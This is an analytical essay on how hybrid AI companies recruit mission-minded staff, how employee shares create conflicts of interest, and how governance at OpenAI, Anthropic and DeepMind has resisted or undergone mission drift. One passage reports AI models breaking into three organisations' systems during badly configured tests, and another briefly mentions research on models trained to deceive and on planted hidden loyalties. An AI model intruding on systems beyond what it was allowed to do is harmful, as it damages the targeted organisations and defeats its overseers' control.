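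Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled workers who care about their employer's mission. In a simplified version, a worker chooses an effort e, which is also the probability that her project succeeds. The effort costs her e²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gains π and pays her a bonus b, and she gets satisfaction worth θ from having served the mission. Her best choice is

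e = b + θ

so a larger bonus makes her work harder, and so does a mission she shares. An employer who knows this, and who does not have to beat a rival's offer, does best to set the bonus at

b = (π − θ)/2

as long as θ is smaller than π.

In an invented example where π is $0.8 million, a worker who does not care about the mission gets a bonus of $400,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who values success at $400,000 for its own sake gets a bonus of $200,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. If rivals also want to hire her, the employer may have to raise her bonus to $400,000. She then succeeds 80% of the time, because she is motivated by the larger bonus as well as by the mission.

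A nonprofit that shares its workers' mission can pay them less and still get good work. A hybrid AI company has to pay well because it competes with large technology companies for staff, but it can also benefit from employing people who share its mission. However, Besley and Ghatak found that staff who match an organisation's mission closely can make it more resistant to change.

In this model, θ depends on what the worker believes, so if she believes a false claim about the mission, she works just as hard as she would if it were true.

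### One researcher and three job offers

Belief in a mission also affects which jobs people take. Suppose a researcher would give up as much as $250,000 a year in pay to do mission work. A nonprofit offers her $180,000 and an ordinary company offers $400,000. The nonprofit job is worth $430,000 a year to her, so she takes it and in effect donates $220,000 of labour a year.

Now a third employer offers her $400,000 and also claims to pursue the mission. She is not sure whether to believe it. If p is the probability she gives to the claim, the job is worth

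$400,000 + p × $250,000

which is more than $430,000 whenever p is above 12%. She can think the company is probably wrong or insincere about its mission and still prefer it to the nonprofit.

More generally, if the company pays W, the nonprofit pays N and she values the mission at M, she moves when

p > 1 − (W − N)/M

With the same two salaries, the required confidence rises quickly for people who care more about the mission.

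| Value she puts on mission work | Choice without the hybrid | Confidence the hybrid needs |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Ordinary company | Any at all |
| $250,000 | Nonprofit | More than 12% |
| $500,000 | Nonprofit | More than 56% |
| $1 million | Nonprofit | More than 78% |

The hybrid form causes this effect, because she would stay at the nonprofit if the company offered only the claim or only the high pay. The company would have to pay her more than $430,000 if it didn't make the claim, and a second nonprofit with a doubtful claim and no high pay would be worth less to her than the first. The law lets a nonprofit pay high salaries if they are reasonable for the work, but the nonprofit would have to find donors willing to fund them, while a hybrid can use investors' money.

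A hybrid may have only a small advantage over a nonprofit in recruitment, but that is enough to decide where someone works if she is close to undecided between them. If she chooses the hybrid, the nonprofit loses a labour donation of $220,000 a year, which is the pay she would have given up to work there. The hybrid receives no such donation because it pays her the market rate.

The example assumes that the job does no harm. If she thinks a frontier developer that doesn't pursue the mission makes the world worse, and counts working for one as a loss of $250,000 a year, she would need to be more than 56% confident in the company's claim. An AI company can recruit altruists much more easily if they think it is harmless at worst than if they think it could be dangerous.

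### Experiments on purpose and pay

Economists have tested whether an employer's stated social purpose changes what pay people accept, who applies and how they behave at work. The experiments used short, low-paid online jobs, which are very different from AI research, but they can separate the effect of the purpose from the effects of other differences between employers.

Burbano ran her first experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents. She asked 434 workers for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job. Before they answered, 342 of them read a message about the employer's donations to charity, and the other 92 did not. She then offered a randomly chosen payment, and only workers who had asked for that much or less could do the job, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

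Workers who saw a message asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the rest, a difference that was only marginally significant. Nearly all of it came from workers with perfect ratings. Without a message, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

For the second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a site for freelancers. Some applicants read that the company aimed to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. They bid $73.10 on average, 44% less than the $130.59 average among those who did not read this.

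That figure is probably too high. There were only 79 bids, and a few very high ones raised the average in the group that saw no message. When Burbano removed the extreme bids and adjusted for applicants' experience and other characteristics, the difference fell to about $30. The message also promised excellent service to customers, which may itself have affected the bids.

Even so, the start-up only stated an intention and gave no evidence for it. If an unsupported sentence can lead workers to bid less for data entry jobs, an AI company that employs well-known safety researchers may not find it hard to persuade applicants.

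In Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers, those who took the employer's charity as a sign that it would treat them well asked for less money, but those who said the charity made them feel good did not ask for significantly less. These are correlations, but they suggest that some workers accepted lower pay because they expected a fair employer, not because they wanted to donate their labour. Similarly, a safety-minded reputation might attract AI researchers who simply expect a considerate place to work.

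Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, varied both purpose and pay in a hiring experiment. They set up their own data company and advertised for staff in 12 American cities. About 1,100 people asked for details, and the company emailed each of them a randomly chosen offer of $11 or $15 an hour. Half of the emails also included four sentences about the company's work for charities, which it did at cost.

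| Share who applied | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary description | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| Description with a social purpose | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The extra $4 an hour raised the application rate by about 11 percentage points. The four sentences about purpose raised it by about 8, and their effect was about the same at both wages.

Hedblom and colleagues found that social purpose and higher pay reinforced each other in attracting better workers. They hired 170 applicants and estimated how well each worked, apart from the effects of learning and daily circumstances. Recruiting with a social purpose raised average accuracy by about 4%, recruiting with a higher wage raised it by about 13%, and recruiting with both raised it by 21%. If the same holds for AI, well-paid jobs with a mission will attract unusually able people, including some whom nonprofits would most like to hire.

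Reminders of the purpose also affected existing staff. On days when their work was for a charity, they spent 24% less time on each item and 43% less time idle between items, with almost no loss of accuracy. An altruistic donor might find this less encouraging than a manager would, because if employees of a frontier developer work harder out of belief in its mission, they may speed up whatever it builds, including more powerful models.

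Purpose can also make people behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2017) reported that an employer's social responsibility led 20% more workers to shirk, in a study of more than 3,000. In the published version (2021), the figures are 24% and more than 1,500 workers. According to the Chicago Booth business school, workers in one of the experiments cheated more after learning that their employer was donating to UNICEF, although the quality of their work did not change significantly.

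List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do something wrong. An AI researcher might similarly tolerate a risky decision because the company's work feels worthwhile overall, but nobody has tested this.

Workers may also distrust an employer's motives. Cassar and Meier (2017) argue in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* that linking pay to a good cause can send a negative signal about the employer. A company that advertises its mission mainly to keep wages low could deter the people it wants to hire.

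All of these employers were companies that did some good on the side. No experiment compared a nonprofit with a hybrid that claimed the same mission, which is the choice in the worked example. The studies suggest that people respond to both purpose and pay, but they do not show how often a hybrid draws someone away from a nonprofit.

### Who has moved

The pay gap between frontier developers and nonprofits seems to be wider than in the worked example. An online commenter estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's fifth-highest-paid employee received about $184,000 in 2023, according to its tax filing. But it also employed people through a company that did not have to publish salaries, so some staff may have earned more.

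The pay gap is about $366,000, though this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years and different kinds of job. With that gap, even someone who values mission work at $500,000 a year would prefer a hybrid if she thought its claim to do such work was more than 27% likely to be true.

The best-known moves are from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Karnofsky joined in 2025, but his case is weak evidence about the effect of pay, because his family already had a large stake in the company. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, notes that the stake made it impossible for people to see him as independent, wherever he worked.

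Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of advanced AI and led the team that examined its main beliefs about the subject. He left in the autumn of 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models, and published a long explanation of his decision.

Carlsmith was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors, because he thought it had a better attitude to safety. The mission therefore affected his choice between companies, which is consistent with the worked example. He also wrote that his shares were worth too much to turn down casually.

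He thought the kind of technology his new employer, Anthropic, was building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play a part in this. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He still expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

His reasoning also differs from the worked example in that he was willing to work at a company that did harm overall if his own job there did good. An applicant who thinks this way can decide whether the job is worth doing without deciding whether the company's mission is genuine.

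Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the talent in AI safety. If most specialists work in one place, they may start to think alike and may hesitate to criticise it, and a single mistake could affect much of the field. He thought his job would be more valuable at Anthropic than elsewhere, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

Two of his former colleagues joined nonprofits instead that year. Tom Davidson went to Forethought and Lukas Finnveden to Redwood Research. Listing only the people who went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic would make the flow look more one-sided than it was.

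In another much-discussed departure, several staff left Epoch AI in 2025 to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments for training AI agents and hopes eventually to automate all work. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and Open Philanthropy was one of its main funders. Mechanize does not present itself as a safety company, so a safety mission combined with high pay cannot explain why the staff left.

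Mechanize shows that skills and knowledge developed with charitable money can pass straight into an ordinary company. Its founders might have started a similar company without working at Epoch, but their time there gave them expertise and a reputation. A funder worried about this has to consider grants to nonprofits as well as investments in hybrids.

Training programmes could provide better evidence than a few well-known departures. MATS pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and its graduates go on to both nonprofits and AI companies. But counting how many still work on AI safety would not show how many chose companies over nonprofits, because the count would include both someone on Anthropic's safety team and someone at a small charity.

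Researchers do not know whether hybrids have reduced the number of people working at AI safety nonprofits, or by how much. To measure this, they would need to know which offers each person received, what each employer would have paid, and which job the person would have taken if the hybrid had not existed. They would also need to follow people who never entered AI safety and find out who replaced those who left nonprofits. No public dataset seems to contain this information.

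### Whether hybrids enlarged the field

The worked example also supports the companies' defenders. A researcher who values the mission at $200,000 would have joined an ordinary company, so the nonprofits don't lose a recruit when a hybrid hires her. If the hybrid pays as much as the ordinary company, even slight confidence in its claim is enough to attract her. Far more people work at technology companies than at AI safety charities, so most of a hybrid's recruits could come from the industry even if it also hires many of the charities' staff.

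Whether a company with both charitable and commercial aims enlarges the AI safety field depends on what its recruits do. Suppose it hires 10 safety researchers from nonprofits and 90 engineers from other companies. If all 10 researchers continue their safety work and 20 of the engineers take it up, the field grows by 20 people. But the other 70 engineers now help build frontier models, at a company that might not exist without its altruistic backers.

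Karnofsky accepts part of this objection. He told Wiblin that some people work on making AI more capable because they care about safety. He would welcome the slight slowdown if they all left, but he thinks their departure would do more harm than good. He also expects that Anthropic's competitors would find it easier to hire people who wanted to work at the frontier if Anthropic dropped out.

He also thinks the work has changed. AI safety once consisted largely of theory and persuasion, which suited few people. In the interview he listed 39 projects that excited him, many of them with clear goals. Researchers can train a model to deceive and test ways of catching it, build filters that stop users from getting around a model's safeguards, or look for hidden loyalties that someone planted during training. This work needs engineers, security specialists, lawyers and managers as well as theorists.

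Some safety work is easier inside a frontier developer, and some may be impossible anywhere else. An outside researcher can propose rules for how Claude should behave, but only Anthropic can train Claude to follow them. Employees can also study models before release. But Karnofsky does not think everyone should join a company. He thinks independent groups may be just as effective and have advantages of their own. Safety companies such as Apollo Research and Elicit can also offer shares without training frontier models.

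People who join AI companies may lose some freedom to speak. Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he negotiated what he could publish. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. He also expected informal pressure and lack of time to restrict him, and said that if he could no longer write as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

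Altruistic organisations have also helped the companies recruit. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, lists jobs at frontier developers on its job board. In 2023 a critic complained to the charity about adverts for roles such as IT support and product management, which had no obvious connection to safety. The critic thought many readers would not know about the companies' records and should at least see a warning.

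80,000 Hours removed one of the job listings but defended the rest. It thought that working at an AI company, even outside safety roles, could be the best step for some readers, and it had published a long article on the risks and benefits. The critic doubted that most applicants would read the article. In terms of the worked example, a listing from a trusted charity makes an applicant think the company's claim is more likely to be true, and a small increase may be enough to persuade her.

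When asked why it would be better for less altruistic people to fill these jobs, the critic said it was preferable for the companies to hire less talented staff. The critic also thought a public refusal by the whole AI safety community would have more effect than one person's choice. This reasoning resembles the argument about investors who each assume that someone else will pay. It is weaker for routine jobs, which the companies could probably fill easily, than for the few researchers with rare skills.

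Disillusioned staff can also leave to start another company. An April Fools' post on the EA Forum, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, satirized this by proposing it as a new idea, with a nonprofit board in control to keep the new company safe. Anthropic's founders had already left OpenAI, which had such a board, and their departure had created another competitor.

### Whether safety staff should hold shares

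Shares make up a large part of pay at AI companies. They help a company hire, but they also give its employees a personal reason to want it to succeed commercially. This is a particular problem when those employees judge whether a model is safe. An employee who holds $2 million in shares and expects a delayed release to cut the share price by 5% would expect to lose $100,000 if the company followed her advice to delay.

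After Carlsmith announced his move, a commenter asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The commenter thought that anyone who might have to say a model was unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Evidence about AI risk is nearly always unclear, so even honourable people can find excuses not to speak up.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. It could bias what employees believe, and could lead even someone who saw the danger clearly to act in their own interest. He pointed out that it was greatest for a company's leaders, who own the most shares and have the most influence. He still planned to accept his shares for now, partly to donate money and partly for personal reasons such as security and the freedom to fund his own projects. He said he might give them up if his role or the situation changed.

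Another Anthropic employee said that their shares had very little effect on their decisions, and that they did not notice themselves thinking about the share price when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money. They thought their friends, their status and the wish to stay in the know biased them more. A reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

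If colleagues bias people more than money does, refusing shares will solve only part of the problem. One participant disagreed with the employee's conclusion and thought safety staff should both refuse the shares and have a plan for resisting the views of the people around them.

Participants also disagreed about whether owning shares in a company makes someone more credible. Inside the company, an employee who argues for a costly precaution may be more persuasive if they would lose money from it too. Outsiders find it easier to trust a speaker with no shares, because they often cannot tell what is in the company's interest, and some dismiss warnings about AI as marketing.

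Carlsmith distinguished between several possible rules, which would have different effects on hiring:

- Frontier developers could pay everyone in cash, which would remove this conflict for leaders as well.
- They could pay only their safety staff in cash, at the same total value as other employees' pay.
- They could give safety staff no shares and no compensation for the loss, so that safety jobs paid less than jobs improving the models.
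- They could leave the rules alone, while other people put informal pressure on safety staff to refuse their shares.

The last two would make safety work less attractive to researchers who also care about money. In the worked example, suppose half of the company's $400,000 offer is in shares. If the researcher has to refuse them, the company pays her only $20,000 more than the nonprofit, and she moves only if she is more than 92% confident in the company's mission. Critics who want talent to stay in nonprofits might welcome this, but the company would still need safety staff and might hire people who care less about safety and are happy to keep their shares. Replacing the shares with cash of equal value avoids this problem, because the confidence she needs in order to move stays at 12%.

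Some Anthropic employees have pledged part of their shares to charity, which reduces their personal gain but still leaves them wanting the share price to rise. Selling the shares would weaken that incentive more, but this was difficult while Anthropic was private because staff had to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Its stock market listing should make selling easier once any limits on sales by employees expire. Employees who sell will still have an interest in the price while they expect to receive more shares.

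## Whether the mission survives commercial capital

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move from its stated purpose towards whatever its funding rewards. At an AI company, employees with shares, investors and the firms that supply its computers all want the company to grow. People who backed OpenAI or Anthropic because of their missions were betting that the founders' convictions, or the legal arrangements they set up, would counter this drift.

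### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" to describe how a company can come to act without scruples even when most of its owners have them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their argument and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Hart and Zingales had in mind companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange. The drift happens in steps:

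1. A company behaves well at some cost to its profits. Hart and Zingales call such a company "clean".
2. A bidder offers the shareholders more than the market price, and plans to earn the money back by making the company "dirty".
3. Each shareholder weighs the offer against the harm, but counts the harm only as far as they feel responsible for it. A small holding almost never decides a takeover, so they sell, even if they would prefer the company to stay clean.
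4. Directors who want to keep control see this coming and adopt the dirty strategy before a bidder can.

Directors may do the same when there is no bidder, because many wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

The third step can be written as a simple rule. A shareholder sells when

g > λ × q × D

where g is their gain from selling, D is the damage to other people, q is the chance that their own sale decides the outcome, and λ is how much they mind a dollar of damage they have caused.

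Suppose a million people own one share each. The bidder offers $1 a share above the market price, the dirty strategy would do $5 million of damage, and λ is 0.5. Someone who owned the whole company would gain $1 million but mind the damage as much as losing $2.5 million, so they would refuse. For the owner of one share, q might be one in ten million. That owner would gain $1 and mind the damage only as much as losing 25 cents, so they sell, and so does everyone else. The same people would reject the dirty strategy in a vote, because a vote affects their gain only if it also decides whether the damage happens.

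A founder can try to prevent this by taking power away from shareholders, whether by writing the clean strategy into the charter, issuing shares with unequal voting rights, or handing control to a board that shareholders cannot replace.

OpenAI and Anthropic both took some control away from shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. As young private companies, they had no scattered shareholders. They depended on staff with rare skills and on technology companies with vast computing power. Start-ups seldom have the cash to pay for either in full, so they pay partly in shares. The chapter calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits "superstakeholders".

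Holding shares changes what employees and suppliers want. An employee on salary alone has reason to prefer caution, because they may lose their job if a risky strategy fails and gain little if it succeeds. Shares give them a reason to favour the risk, since success could make them rich. Employees and suppliers can also halt the company by leaving, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do.

The chapter considers paying staff in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards usually run for three years, while the worst consequences of today's research might take much longer to appear. The company could also sell debt that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. It could then pay staff in cash, but it would be hard to find enough lenders who care about the mission.

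### OpenAI from 2015 to the failed dismissal

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose directors owed their duty to its charitable purpose. When it set up a capped-profit company in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept full control of the whole organisation. OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and the partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of profit.

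Under the cap, someone who invested $10 million at the highest multiple could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI also promised that investors would have no commercial rights over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. These protections were strong on paper, since shareholders could neither replace the board nor claim unlimited profits.

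The board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Large numbers of employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered them all jobs. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, venture capitalists also joined the campaign to reinstate him. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

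Staff had a lot of money at stake. A planned sale of their shares was in doubt because outside investors were pulling out and considering whether to value the company at zero. The sale went ahead three months later at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft could also have stopped OpenAI's work by withdrawing its servers, as Altman had acknowledged in an interview.

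These events fit the theory of superstakeholders well, though they do not prove it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* presents its account of what happened as speculation. Employees may have trusted Altman or thought that the directors had treated him unfairly, in which case they would have threatened to leave even without shares. For a donor, their motives matter less than the fact that the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last a week.

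In May 2024 Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon moved to Anthropic.

### The attempt to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its business a public benefit corporation (PBC) and leave the nonprofit with a minority stake and no control. The nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The announcement did not list AI safety among these areas.

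OpenAI could not simply do this, because it was a charity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over its assets and purpose, and former employees and campaigners urged them to use that authority. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It completed a different restructuring in October 2025, once the attorneys general had obtained about 20 commitments.

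Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, went through the terms in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded the following month.

| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the company | The nonprofit's board could direct it on any matter | The nonprofit elects the company's directors and can dismiss them; a two-thirds vote of investors can also dismiss them |
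| Mission against profit | The mission came first in everything | The mission comes first on safety and security only |
| Releases of new models | Under the nonprofit board's general control | A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt them |
| Money | Everything above the investors' caps | A 26% stake, and a right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit and humanity; Microsoft's licence would not cover it | The company can sell it; Microsoft's rights run until 2032 |

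OpenAI also kept its charter, in which it promises to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first.

The new financial terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well and worse if it does extremely well, which is the outcome the old caps were designed for. Suppose those caps added up to $300 billion and investors would have been paid in full before the nonprofit got anything. If OpenAI eventually paid out $350 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the caps, compared with $91 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $700 billion under the caps, compared with $260 billion from the stake. The nonprofit's right to extra shares narrows this second gap, but OpenAI has not published the terms of that right.

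The attorneys general can meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and they can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreements. OpenAI must also give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight. Whitmer thought the outcome far better than the December plan, harder to compare with the previous arrangement, and "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". That last criticism carries more weight because he had helped to lead the opposition and so had some reason to present the concessions as a victory.

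Much depends on the Safety and Security Committee, which then had four directors. They were part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, and almost everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's. Whitmer doubted that they would block a product worth billions of dollars. He wanted the nonprofit to hire staff for the committee and appoint a real expert in AI safety. The committee gained such an expert in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it.

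Fortune (2026) reports that the legal scholar Jesse Fried thinks the restructuring has not solved the basic problem. The board had the legal authority it needed in November 2023 too, but employees and suppliers defeated it, and they still hold shares. The new committee's narrower power may be easier to use, though, because delaying one model would threaten employees' fortunes less than dismissing the chief executive did.

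OpenAI's structure has survived so far. On 18 May 2026, a federal jury ruled against Musk's suit over the company's change of direction, and OpenAI remains a private company under the nonprofit's partial control. It may list its shares as early as 2027 and has reportedly sought new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

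OpenAI has drifted from its founding commitments. It first promised that nobody would profit from its work, then promised to limit the profits, and has now dropped the limit. Charity law stopped it from going further by giving two public officials power over the organisation that its board could not give away.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has the same authority over it as over a charity. Its mission depends on its legal duties as a public benefit corporation, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven founders.

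The duties are weak on their own, as Carol N and Austin concede. Courts generally won't second-guess how a PBC's directors strike the balance if they act with care and have no conflict of interest.

The law does not motivate directors to pursue a company's mission, so Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to do so. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect one another, though Anthropic's board chose the first five, most of whom had ties to effective altruism. Under the charter of the time, the trust would gain the right to choose three of five directors in May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculated that the trust would have this right by 2025 at the latest.

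Anthropic announced only in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust held a majority on its board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that one of them resigned the next month, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. He also found that the trust was down to three members. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. None is an expert in alignment, though Bernanke has endorsed a book warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. They are an odd choice if the trust exists to recognise when a model is too dangerous.

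The documents for the 2026 listing describe a board of seven. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains how the seats work:

- The trust elects three directors by itself.
- Ordinary shareholders and the founders elect three others, and the founders' majority of the general vote decides.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

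The trust's majority therefore depends on a director whom the founders have accepted. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would need the votes of four directors, and it can be sure of replacing only three. If the seventh director sides with the founders, they have the majority. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors there, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. Anthropic has used this exemption to give a founder a say in who fills the seventh seat.

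Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly told La Nación that the trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point, because it does not make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's powers have always been limited. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required majority would grow over time. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

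Some lawyers think it is sensible to let investors remove the guardians of a company's mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) examine Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept power over the company's social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. They conclude that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. They say this risk can explain why Anthropic gave investors a "kill switch" to get rid of the trust.

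This is a fair warning about guardians in general, because people with no money at stake can also be foolish or vain. But a donor who relied on the trust to restrain investors would find the kill switch less comforting, since investors would be most likely to use it when the trust cost them money.

The power to overrule the trust seems to have moved since then. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the October 2026 registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, which have no financial value of their own.

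*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how staff who hold valuable shares can defeat the guardians, as they did at OpenAI. According to thezvi, employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the people with the most votes would be those who have given up the most money. They still have colleagues, careers and remaining shares to think about, and they may want their charities to get as much as possible. But tying votes to pledges is a cleverer answer to the problem than anything OpenAI had in 2023.

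The founders remain the most powerful group. They own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but they are still the kind of superstakeholders the theory warns about. They may well be more committed to the mission than any trustee, which is the argument for putting them in charge. Anthropic's structure therefore relies more on these seven people than on an independent body.

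If most of the founders leave, their special share will disappear, and directors will serve three-year terms that expire at different times, which makes a sudden takeover harder. The trust will then matter much more. Thezvi considers it a good body for overseeing a company but not for AI safety.

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried clients and investors in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Under the terms of the listing, he is probably right, because the trust could hardly dismiss Dario Amodei over a weekend. This reassures investors, but the same limit gives the trust less power to stop a founder who changes his mind about the mission.

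### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company said it might delay or abandon opportunities for the public benefit. Shareholders who object will find it hard to do much, because the founders' votes hinder unwanted mergers, takeover bids and attempts to remove directors, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports.

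These terms deal with amoral drift in its original form. A hostile bidder cannot win control by tempting a million small shareholders, and directors have no reason to believe the law requires them to maximise the share price. Such warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do, though, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that disappointed shareholders cannot sue.

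Anthropic's prospectus lists drift from its mission as a risk. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of the document, says that competition, senior staff leaving or rapid growth might cause this drift. Anthropic presented it as a danger to the culture that makes the company successful. Thezvi thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

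Spending commitments can also put a company under commercial pressure. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on cloud computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing. Thezvi puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion. It had roughly $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could pay about half of what it owes those three suppliers, or a sixth of the total, without earning or raising any more. The suppliers can influence the company without holding votes, because a founder who wanted to stop selling a dangerous model for a year would still have to pay for the computing.

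A listing may help the mission in one respect. Gadinis expects Anthropic to publish more about itself, because shareholders and analysts will ask more questions.

### A dropped promise and two costly decisions

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told La Nación that the real test would come when the public benefit became expensive. Anthropic faced several such tests in 2026, with mixed results.

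Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were not good enough for its models. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Mission drift could explain a change like this, since a pause would have lost Anthropic customers and investors. But the change also fits the argument by Karnofsky and others for having a careful company at the frontier, because a company that stops alone loses its influence over the rest. The decision is therefore little evidence of which motive the founders acted on. It does show that the promise was not binding, because Anthropic could remove it once it became inconvenient. A donor who had given money because of the promise would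 have had no way to object.

Within days of changing the policy, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with both the government and government contractors, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The refusal is better evidence that the mission still had some influence, because agreeing was the commercially safe choice. But refusing may also have benefited the company by pleasing staff and customers.

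That summer Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it announced that it had since halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic has not said what this cost. Its revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi considered slow for the company and blamed mainly on its models being weaker than its rivals'.

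Anthropic made real sacrifices in both cases, but neither required it to fall far behind. The founders now say they will accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever other companies do, but that a general slowdown has to cover the whole industry. Thezvi also interprets the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. A company that believes this cannot easily stop on its own, even with a very idealistic board.

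### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind tried to protect its mission after selling itself to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google agreed to set up an ethics board but never published a list of its members.

DeepMind's founders spent several years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They argued that a single company should not control the most powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, and the combined unit now builds Google's commercial models.

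The founders had little to bargain with by then, because DeepMind had run up large losses and Google paid for its staff and computers. According to DeepMind's accounts for 2019, Google had also waived £1.1 billion of the company's debt. After spending so much, Google had little reason to give up control.

Tallinn and the other early shareholders could not help either, because they had lost their votes in the sale. In one way this is the clearest of the three cases, because DeepMind had neither a nonprofit parent nor a trust, and once the founders had sold, nobody outside Google could hold it to its promises.

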